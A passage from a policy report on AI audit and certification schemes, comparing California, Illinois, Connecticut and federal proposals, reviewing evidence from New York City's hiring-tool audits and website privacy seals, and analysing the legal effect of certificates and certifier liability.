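California's system for designating IVOs could complement Illinois's audit requirement. An Illinois developer could hire an IVO designated by California, so that at least one government had examined its auditor. However, the Illinois requirement takes effect on the same day as California's deadline for writing its criteria, so the first Illinois audits may well start before California has designated any IVOs.

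### Smaller steps in other states

Other states are moving more cautiously. Connecticut has a pilot programme under SB 5, Virginia is studying the idea, and Ohio's HB 628 and a New York proposal would create IVO schemes. TechNet, a technology trade association, told California's lawmakers that the Ohio and Connecticut schemes came from different processes and rested on different assumptions. It worries that a developer could face several incompatible versions of best practice.

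This concern is reasonable for licensing, since an IVO might have to apply separately in each state, but it applies less to frontier developers' duties. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as substantially harmonised, and so in effect a national standard. SB 813 also directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable and to accept reports written for substantially similar requirements.

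### What Congress might do

The Great American AI Act would require some AI developers to be audited and their auditors to be licensed. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican of California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat of Massachusetts) released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO every six months, and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would issue the licences.

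CAISI would set qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice for IVOs. It would also receive their audit results, publish periodic summaries and refer possible violations to the attorney general or another federal agency. It could suspend or revoke an IVO's licence. Developers would have to give IVOs timely access to staff, records and unredacted documents.

Under this draft, an IVO would assess whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, as well as whether the developer complied with the law. This would close the gap in Illinois, where a company can pass by faithfully following a weak framework. It would also give private firms far more influence, because they would have to decide what counts as adequate, and a disagreement between a developer and its IVO could be very expensive for both. CAISI's standards of practice would therefore matter a great deal.

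CAISI would see the results of every audit, so it could compare IVOs. If one never found a problem while four others regularly did, CAISI could ask why. California's agency won't be able to make this comparison from the annual reports it receives. CAISI would still be both tester and licenser, which is a flaw.

The draft and the FRONTIER AI Act, a separate federal bill, were still proposals in early December 2026. When Newsom signed California's laws in September, he called on the federal government to adopt national rules.

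Anthropic has also moved towards supporting compulsory assessment. In 2024 it supported third-party testing but thought governments and companies should experiment before settling the details. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the authorities should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. He proposed compulsory third-party testing of models above a threshold of computing power, covering risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

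Anthropic's accompanying framework, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, would have evaluators publish their own review of a developer's risk report and state whether they disagreed with it. It also suggests exploring licences for evaluators and paying them from public or pooled funds. This goes further than SB 813 on publication and funding. Outsiders would learn more from a published disagreement than from a statement of substantial compliance, particularly about risks that nobody can yet measure well.

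### The White House accord

For now, the federal government is relying on promises. The White House accord with AI companies of 29 September 2026 sets no penalties for a company that breaks it. According to reporting in December, the companies would engage auditors by 31 December. OpenAI presented its four embedded assessors as fulfilling the accord.

Companies that want government contracts and favourable rules have some reason to keep a promise to the president, and a promise can take effect much sooner than a law. Illinois, for example, won't require its first audits until 2028. But a company can easily announce that it has hired an auditor, and the announcement reveals little about the quality of the audit. The company could meet the December deadline with a thorough examination or with something close to contract research. If the audit is superficial, the government can complain but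 can't impose a fine under the accord.

The table compares the two Californian laws, the Illinois law and the federal draft.

| | Who must be assessed | Who approves the assessor | Against what | Who sees the report | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 813** | Nobody | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | Methods the IVO proposes in its application | No rule for findings; the state gets a yearly report on methods | No penalty for the developer; an IVO that misbehaves can lose its designation |
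| **California AB 1405** | Nobody | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | The audited company | The auditor suggests remedies; no penalty for the company under this law |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Nobody | The law and the developer's own framework | Attorney general and emergency agency; the public gets a summary and a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
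| **Great American AI Act (draft)** | Large frontier developers, every six months | CAISI licenses IVOs | The law and the adequacy of the developer's framework | CAISI, which publishes combined findings | Referral to the attorney general or another agency |

### Is it too early to designate anyone?

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, opposed SB 813 even after lawmakers removed the commission. California had no general requirement for AI audits, and the Alliance's main objection was that the state should decide which uses of AI need outside verification, and what an audit should examine, before creating a class of official verifiers. It argued that designating verifiers now could favour particular methods before anyone knows which work best. It also said customers could come to expect a state-designated IVO where another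 safeguard would be more suitable.

The Assembly committee had reached almost the opposite conclusion eight weeks earlier. It inferred that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them, what standards apply and how to keep auditors independent. The committee had looked at why so many Californian audit requirements had failed, and it quoted a letter opposing AB 1405 from the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business groups. The groups called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and wanted auditors to have proper credentials, clear standards and something to lose if they were negligent.

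One group of companies wants credible auditors to exist before there is a duty to hire them, and another wants the duty in place before the state identifies credible auditors. If lawmakers accepted both arguments, they could never start. Starting with a voluntary designation seems safer, because a poor first set of criteria would do less damage while nobody has to use an IVO. Illinois has also weakened the Alliance's argument, because the largest developers will need auditors in 2028 whether or not California thinks the methods are mature.

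Supporters of SB 813 made a similar case. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told the committee that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI, and that this gap would become harder to defend as systems grew more capable. It also praised the bill for leaving technical requirements to a body that could update them, instead of fixing them in law. That body was the commission, so this argument doesn't apply well to the final version.

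Fathom argued that IVOs could adapt faster than conventional regulation. It cited as precedents America's private accounting standards board, NIST's cybersecurity frameworks and LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings. The first two mainly show that specialists outside a legislature can write rules that companies will follow. They are weaker evidence for licensing the people who check compliance, as SB 813 does.

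McNerney's reply was more political. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he argued that California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. He also noted that the governor's expert panel had recommended third-party evaluation, but neither point shows that the methods are ready.

The Alliance's second objection, that the criteria are thin, is stronger. SB 813 doesn't require an applicant to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation, or independent validation of its methods. The agency must consider whether an applicant has "sufficient technical expertise", which SB 813 doesn't define. The Alliance warned that a state designation would still give an organisation credibility with customers, courts and the public.

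The law requires the agency to write requirements for expertise, credible methods and independence, although McNerney's office describes the law as creating them. The agency has more than a year to do so and could add everything on the Alliance's list without new legislation, but whether it will is uncertain. Demanding a long record of comparable work would also shut out most newcomers to a very young field and favour large accounting and consulting firms, including EY, which is a member of the Alliance.

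The June version would have had the commission publish standards for IVOs to assess systems against, with objective criteria for advanced systems. The Alliance welcomed the removal of these standards, but their absence leaves the agency with less to compare an applicant's methods with. The final law addresses two of the gaps the committee identified by setting out who may audit and how to keep auditors independent. It largely leaves open what standards they should apply.

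The Alliance would prefer California to rely on international standards and accreditation. ISO's AI committee has already published more than 20 standards, and using them would spare companies from meeting different requirements in each state. SB 813 partly follows this approach. The agency must consider existing standards and align with them where practicable, but it can depart from them. Accreditation would help exclude the unqualified applicants the Alliance worries about, but it is poor at catching incorrect certificates.

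The Alliance also recommended impact assessments and risk management programmes as established alternatives to outside audits. These are useful, and an outside assessor would want to read them, but companies carry them out themselves, so replacing audits with them would leave developers judging their own products.

Finally, the Alliance feared that the law would make voluntary audits compulsory in practice, because courts may treat an audit as relevant evidence and companies may therefore buy one as a precaution. People who want more outside assessment would count that in the law's favour. But it would also create demand for the cheapest audit that looks respectable in court, so the agency's unwritten criteria would matter more.

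## Whether audit and certification schemes have worked

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to buy an independent audit of certain hiring tools every year. This has produced some evidence of what happens when a law creates demand for AI audits, and most of it is discouraging.

An audit or certification scheme could be said to work if companies comply with it, if the systems improve, or if the public has good reason to trust the systems that pass. A scheme can achieve one of these without the others. For example, every employer in New York could post an audit while the tools stayed as biased as before, and people could trust a popular label without good reason. No study of AI schemes has been as thorough as the Gujarat experiment, which measured both the honesty of the audits and the pollution that followed.

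### What New York's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor each year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. These duties fall on the employer, not on the tool's developer. In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) attribute this mainly to the limits of the city's powers, since few developers have their headquarters there.

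The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, a convention in discrimination law called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so B could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. The council was relying on publicity to make job seekers avoid employers with biased tools and to make employers press developers for better ones.

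### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) organised 155 Cornell University students to check 391 employers less than four months after the law took effect. The students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes in total, as a keen applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both. Most of the employers were companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for shops or restaurants. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

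The 95% of these employers for which no audit was found were not necessarily all breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit that it has kept private or put where nobody can find it. Outsiders can't establish a violation from a missing audit, although they can confirm compliance when they find one. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

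The 18 audits don't establish a compliance rate, because it is unknown how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. The rate would be 90% if only 20 employers used one, but 9% if 200 did.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. B could give A's ranking the same weight as a recruiter's opinion and conclude that it needs no audit, while another employer using the same tool has to post one. Nobody outside B can see how its managers weigh the ranking. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right.

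The city was warned about this loophole while it was writing its rules. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the final draft and found that campaigners repeatedly asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it.

Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation, whereas a published impact ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a much larger discrimination case. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed were below 0.8. The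 published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

A longer search found more audits but didn't remove the ambiguity. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits, published in 44 reports by early November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, though a single low ratio among a dozen is enough for an audit to count. For 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found only 13 successors from 2024. Some of the other employers may have ignored the annual deadline, but others may have stopped using the tool and so not needed a new audit.

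### How the city enforced the law

A regulator could settle much of this by asking employers what software they use and how. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints. This was unlikely to produce many cases, because rejected applicants seldom know whether software played a part, let alone how much weight the employer gave it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review calling the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had checked the postings of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also called the city's 311 information line with test complaints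 about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department admitted its technical expertise was limited but did not consistently ask the city's technology office for help.

The Comptroller found that the city missed faults in the audits employers had posted. The findings don't show how many employers should have posted an audit and didn't, so the compliance rate is still unknown.

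Enforcement may now become stricter. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and said it would interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Such inquiries are needed to test an employer's claim that the law doesn't apply. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, says the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities. A month earlier, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in June 2025, and it is unclear whether the city has brought one since.

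Connecticut borrowed from New York's law but left out the audits. From October 2027, its employers will have to tell applicants about automated hiring tools, and courts hearing discrimination claims may consider anti-bias testing. This gives employers a reason to test, but not to publish the results. Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, which New York's audit requirement never did. Enforcing that ban still depends on someone detecting the effect.

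### Whether hiring tools became fairer

Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether Local Law 144 is reducing discrimination or increasing it. Gerchick and colleagues looked for changes by comparing employers' 2023 and 2024 audits in the 13 pairs they had. Some of the later audits appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, while others mixed old and new data. Without version numbers, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed. If the impact ratio for women rose from 0.75 to 0.85, the tool might have improved, or the auditor might have used data from different applicants.

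About three-quarters of the audit reports used records of real applicants, which gives them one advantage over tests with invented CVs. If A's tool marks people down for career breaks and so ranks mothers lower, the ratio for women should be lower even if nobody thought to test for career breaks.

But many real applicants don't state their sex or race. In 83% of the audits, some of this information was missing, and the auditor leaves those applicants out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advance, and that *x* further applicants are of unknown group. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie somewhere between

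*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Suppose another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women and all failed, the women's rate would be 45/120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If they were all women and all advanced, it would rise to 1.08. Missing data on fewer than one applicant in ten can therefore change whether the tool meets the four-fifths threshold.

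Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this worst-case assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%, which is still high for audits meant to reassure people.

The prescribed calculation can also hide bias. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how many people in each group score above the median, but an employer may interview only the top tenth. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the auditor reports a perfect ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 15 men and five women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.33.

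Some audits had little connection to any employer's hiring. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer could post an audit that included few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data when there are too few real records, and one audit included scores generated by a random-number function. One auditor announced whether tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data on most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

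Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023, and most thought the law was well-meant but not very effective. Because the legal duty fell on employers, they and their auditors had to persuade developers to share data. Developers worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive information, and auditors often got only limited, controlled access. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Interviewees also disagreed about what independence meant. For some early audits, the employer used another of its own departments, which is only a first-party check under ISO's definitions.

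In the interviews, two auditors described benefits of the law. One said it had got clients thinking about responsible AI and had left each of them with a single document describing its system. The other said such documents let ordinary staff take part in decisions about AI. These are real gains if they last, but both auditors sell the service, and a company can keep better records without its tool becoming any fairer.

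### When a seal attracts the wrong applicants

Voluntary schemes have a different weakness, and the clearest evidence of it comes from the website privacy seals of twenty years ago. TRUSTe sold seals that sites could display on their registration and checkout pages. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such private seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one.

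His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and recorded how they behaved. It gave each site's sign-up form a unique email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed any programs the site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman matched the ratings for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a competitor, BBBOnLine:

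| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Untrustworthy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a careful visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

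A site that means to sell its visitors' addresses has more to gain from a privacy badge than a famous shop that people already trust. A strict standard would keep such a site out, but if the badge is easy to earn, the sites with most to hide may be the keenest applicants. Economists call this adverse selection. TRUSTe, which issued privacy badges, relied heavily on sites' descriptions of their own practices and charged those sites fees. It had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

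The decline seems to have been gradual. None of the 28 sites with a seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 sites with one in January 2006 were. Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. In theory, a bad seal should disappear once people learn to ignore it. He suggests that visitors learn slowly, so dishonest later members benefit from the reputation of the honest early ones.

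Edelman's result calls for caution, partly because he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also tested for things TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as bombarding people with email. Edelman replies that visitors took TRUSTe's seal as a general sign of good conduct, which is probably true. Large interactive sites might also have failed more tests because there was more to test, but the result held when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

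TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site first had to change its policies, practices or website. These claims could be true without contradicting Edelman. If many bad sites applied and each became a little better, the seal would have improved the web while still pointing visitors towards worse sites than average. His study measured whether the seal was informative, and it can't show what the same sites would have done without it.

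BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, and Edelman credits this for its better record. The evidence for that is weaker, because BBBOnLine had only three untrustworthy members and the difference could be due to chance. When he compared only sites with forms or downloads, the estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, though not statistically significant. Its stricter approach also didn't spread. BBBOnLine had issued just 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new ones.

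As with TRUSTe, companies volunteer and pay for AI management certificates and largely set their own objectives. Accredited certifiers do look at records and interview staff, which should deter the worst applicants. But nobody seems to have compared the behaviour of certified and uncertified AI systems on a similar scale, so it is unclear whether these checks deter enough of them. Such a comparison would be harder for AI than for websites, because SiteAdvisor could visit any website, while an outsider would need permission to send even one CV to A's ranking tool, which is behind its customers' logins.

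### Whether people trust labels for good reason

People respond to AI labels, at least in surveys. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased respondents' trust in the systems and willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were higher. In the interviews, labels seemed to ease worries about privacy more than worries about the model's performance, which is likely to be the bigger concern for someone applying for a job.

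These findings are about trust, which is only worth having if the system deserves it. Respondents reacted to a label on a described system, so their opinions couldn't be compared with its actual performance. *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, based on interviews with 15 experts and 15 lay users, can help explain what people take a certificate to mean, but interviews can't establish whether certified systems are better either.

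One TRUSTe client reported more registrations after displaying the seal, and Edelman cites research finding that merchants on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers if they had a seal. A survey of whether the seal increased shoppers' trust might have made TRUSTe look like a success.

In New York, published audits have given job applicants little basis for trust. Wright and colleagues collected 13 distinct reports and judged that none explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. Most were tables of rates and ratios. The students who searched for the audits had an hour's training and often ran out of time before finding anything. Fewer than a third of the documents they thought might be audits were audits.

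A fair test of a label would use hiring tools whose bias researchers had already measured, some certified and some not. Employers would choose between them, first without seeing the labels and then with them. If the labels led more employers to the fairer tools, employers' trust in the labels would have some basis. If employers chose certified tools more often but did not end up with fairer ones, they would be trusting the label without good reason, as people did with TRUSTe's seal on websites.

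## What a certificate does in law and who answers when it is wrong

Employers can decide how far to trust a certificate. Once a law gives it legal effect, judges and regulators must also take it into account, and it may make a claim harder to win for someone who never relied on it, such as a rejected job applicant.

### Five legal effects, from weakest to strongest

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally has no special legal effect, and nobody has to treat it as true. It informs buyers, who may write it into a contract. If a company exaggerates what its certificate proves, a consumer protection authority may object to the advertising.

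A law can go further and make an audit count as evidence. The final version of SB 813, California's law on independent verification organisations (IVOs), does this. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text reproduced by GovBuddy. Because the clause refers to the fact of an audit and not its result, a failed audit would count too, presumably against the audited company. The clause doesn't say that an IVO must have done the audit. The Business Software Alliance complained that it also doesn't say who "identifies" a standard or how a court should tell which one applies. The clause may not change much, because California's courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards, as the state's consumer attorneys told legislators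 in 2025.

Connecticut's version is narrower. Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot scheme with at most five IVOs from October 2027, replacing a similar pilot in an earlier bill, as the Connecticut General Assembly's own analysis explains. A developer can use proof of verification only when a private party sues for personal injury or property damage, and only about a risk that the state approved the IVO to assess. It can't use the proof against the attorney general or a state agency. A developer that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required is supposed to lose the benefit. (Read literally, this exception also lifts the ban on using the proof against the state, which legislators can hardly have intended.)

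A presumption is stronger because it makes compliance the starting assumption. EU law presumes that a high-risk AI system following a harmonised standard meets the requirements that standard covers. The presumption comes from following the standard, not from a certificate, so a provider could claim it after assessing its own system. An authority can rebut it with evidence. The AI Act also lets authorities act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's safety or fundamental rights.

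For a while, SB 813 included a "rebuttable presumption of due care" for certified developers, which its author agreed to in April 2025. A court could set the presumption aside once it accepted contrary evidence. Someone who sues for negligence has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would probably have helped developers very little.

In the version before that, certification would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional. Senate Judiciary Committee staff noted that this would protect businesses using a certified system as well as its developer. In their example, a company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but sends them out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could recover nothing from the company or the developer.

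Under the Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, independent verification organisations (IVOs) would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Kalkar and colleagues add that the immunity would not cover wilful misconduct. The draft expressly preserves common law remedies, so an injured person could still sue the developer, but not an IVO that had carelessly approved the developer's safety framework.

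A certificate's strongest legal effect is permission to sell. Some biometric systems will need a certificate from a notified body before they can go on sale in the EU, but their developers can still be liable for harm the systems cause. The first version of SB 813, by contrast, would have protected certified developers from liability without requiring a certificate for sale.

### Protection as a reward for volunteering

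Companies need a reason to volunteer for certification, and protection from lawsuits is an obvious one. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the bargain that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, was promoting. A company would opt in, meet a "heightened standard of care" in an area such as children's safety, and get some protection from liability. Sen. Jerry McNerney described a similar exchange of certification for "certain legal protections" when he introduced SB 813 (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney).

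This makes some sense. The threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful only if victims sue and win, and a person harmed by an AI system may never find out what caused the harm. A strict certifier who visits every year could be harder to ignore than that threat. But without a reward, perhaps few companies would apply for certification. *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, from the Connecticut business association CBIA, makes a similar complaint about the state's pilot, which it says doesn't provide "a true legal safe harbor".

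A certificate that shields a developer from liability can remove its reason to fix faults it finds after certification. Suppose A discovers a fault that would cost $500,000 to repair and will otherwise cause $1 million of harm. A will make the repair if it has to pay for the harm, but if its certificate shields it, it saves $500,000 by doing nothing, and the people it injures bear the $1 million. Only a certifier who noticed the fault could then change A's mind. The Senate committee's staff expected this to produce "check-the-box" safety. They also thought businesses would have a reason not to look for dangers in a certified system, because a company that knew nothing could not have caused harm intentionally. A coalition of campaign groups added that the developer would keep its protection even while the attorney general was removing its certifier's designation.

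American law on medical devices suggests one way to decide how much protection from lawsuits a certificate should give. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full approval by the Food and Drug Administration blocks most claims under state law that a device was unsafe. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused that protection to a device cleared through a faster review, which mainly checks that a device resembles one already on sale. The full review took about 1,200 hours on average and the faster one about 20. Even the full review has critics, but the Court at least reserved the protection for devices that a public agency had examined closely.

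No existing AI certificate is based on anything comparable. A few weeks of sampling A's records can't justify taking away an injured person's claim. Connecticut's approach fits the current evidence better, because the developer may show the court its verification and the court can decide how much weight to give it. This gives developers less reason to volunteer for assessment, but a legislature that wants more companies assessed can require it, as Illinois has for the largest developers.

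### If the certified hiring tool discriminates

Suppose employer B is in California and certifier C is an IVO accredited by D. C tested A's ranking tool only on CVs without career breaks and passed it. The tool ranks women lower if they have taken maternity leave, and B rejects a well-qualified mother because of her rank.

Her clearest claim is against B. Employers have a duty not to discriminate against applicants, and federal and California law extend that duty to neutral-looking methods that disadvantage women without a good enough business reason. B can't transfer that duty to a software company or a certifier. She can complain to the state's Civil Rights Department or sue.

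B would presumably offer C's audit as evidence, and SB 813 would make it relevant if it followed an identified standard. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have also treated anti-bias testing as relevant, including its quality, scope and recency, its results, and the response to those results. The audit might therefore stop helping B once her lawyer asked which CVs C had used.

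The same regulations treat a lack of testing as relevant, so an employer with no testing at all may already be at a disadvantage in a hiring case. The Business Software Alliance wanted SB 813 to state that the absence of an audit can't by itself establish fault, but the final law says only that failing to comply with a standard doesn't create liability on its own.

In Connecticut, B could not rely on verification under the pilot, because a discrimination claim is not normally about personal injury or property damage. The state's separate rules on automated hiring tools give applicants no right to sue. Only the attorney general enforces them, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). But the rules also bring these tools under the state's existing discrimination law, which she could use.

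A's liability is less certain. It owes B whatever their contract promises, though software contracts commonly cap damages. Whether it also owes the applicant anything is the issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against a human-resources software company. Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's screening tools had rejected him from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated some of the work of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to be invited to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated, and Workday's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not settle that question because it covers the company's AI governance procedures.

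A and B may each try to blame the other, but neither can argue in defence that the AI system caused the harm autonomously. Another Californian law, AB 316, has barred that defence since January 2026 for anyone who developed, modified or used the system. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill responded to concern that existing liability law might be inadequate for AI. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault, according to the California Legislature. A could therefore argue that B had relied on the ranking in a way the instructions forbade, and the applicant may need to sue both.

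### What the certifier owed, and to whom

C owed A a careful audit because A paid for one, but A is the company least likely to complain that C passed its tool too easily.

B might have a claim if it relied on the certificate. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that an accountant who audits carelessly is generally liable in negligence only to the client, but that people whom the accountant meant to influence with the report can sue over careless misstatements in it. If courts treated AI auditors the same way, B would have to show that C intended buyers like B to rely on its certificate. The applicant's claim would fail because she never saw the certificate.

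Someone with a physical injury might have a stronger claim. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*. The shoes carried the magazine's seal of approval, which she had relied on and which the publisher had put there to encourage sales. The court did not decide whether the publisher had been careless.

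A public authority can also pursue a certifier that breaks its promises. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe, which sold website privacy seals, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual re-checks it had promised. TRUSTe settled and paid $200,000, but the settlement did not compensate anyone who had trusted the seal.

The fullest test of certifiers' liability came from lawsuits over breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed the company's quality system for the certification that European law required. PIP collapsed after French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, and its founder later went to prison. Many of the women therefore sued TÜV Rheinland.

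One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed and asked the German courts for €40,000. TÜV had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing its visits, but had never inspected the company's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it wasn't using the approved gel.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court also said that the role of notified bodies was to protect patients, but left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law.

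The answer then varied by country. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017, though in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could be liable to patients. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that in 2015, and the country's highest civil court revived the claims in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV had been negligent. The French courts looked closely at whether TÜV's auditors should have noticed that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made.

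If courts applied *Schmitt* by analogy to C, its liability would depend largely on what it knew. Clean test results would not have alerted C to the problem with career breaks. But if A's records contained complaints from mothers, and C read them and did nothing, C's position would be much worse. Unfortunately, under this rule a certifier who looks at less has fewer warnings to act on. EU lawmakers partly corrected this for medical devices by requiring notified bodies to make a surprise visit at least once every five years. The AI Act doesn't require surprise visits.

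### The accreditor and the state

D owed C a competent assessment, and it owes its overseers compliance with the standard for accreditors. The applicant can complain to D, which can investigate C and suspend its accreditation. She has no contract with D and didn't rely on its approval, so a claim for damages against D would face the same problems as her claim against C, and there would be one more organisation between her and the mistake.

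Suing the state is harder still. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court considered claims over a fire that started in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 near Paris in 1973 and killed more than 120 people. The airline and the victims' relatives said that American regulators should never have certified the plane, because its waste bin couldn't contain a fire as the rules required. The regulators had left compliance to the manufacturer and spot-checked its work rather than inspecting every part.

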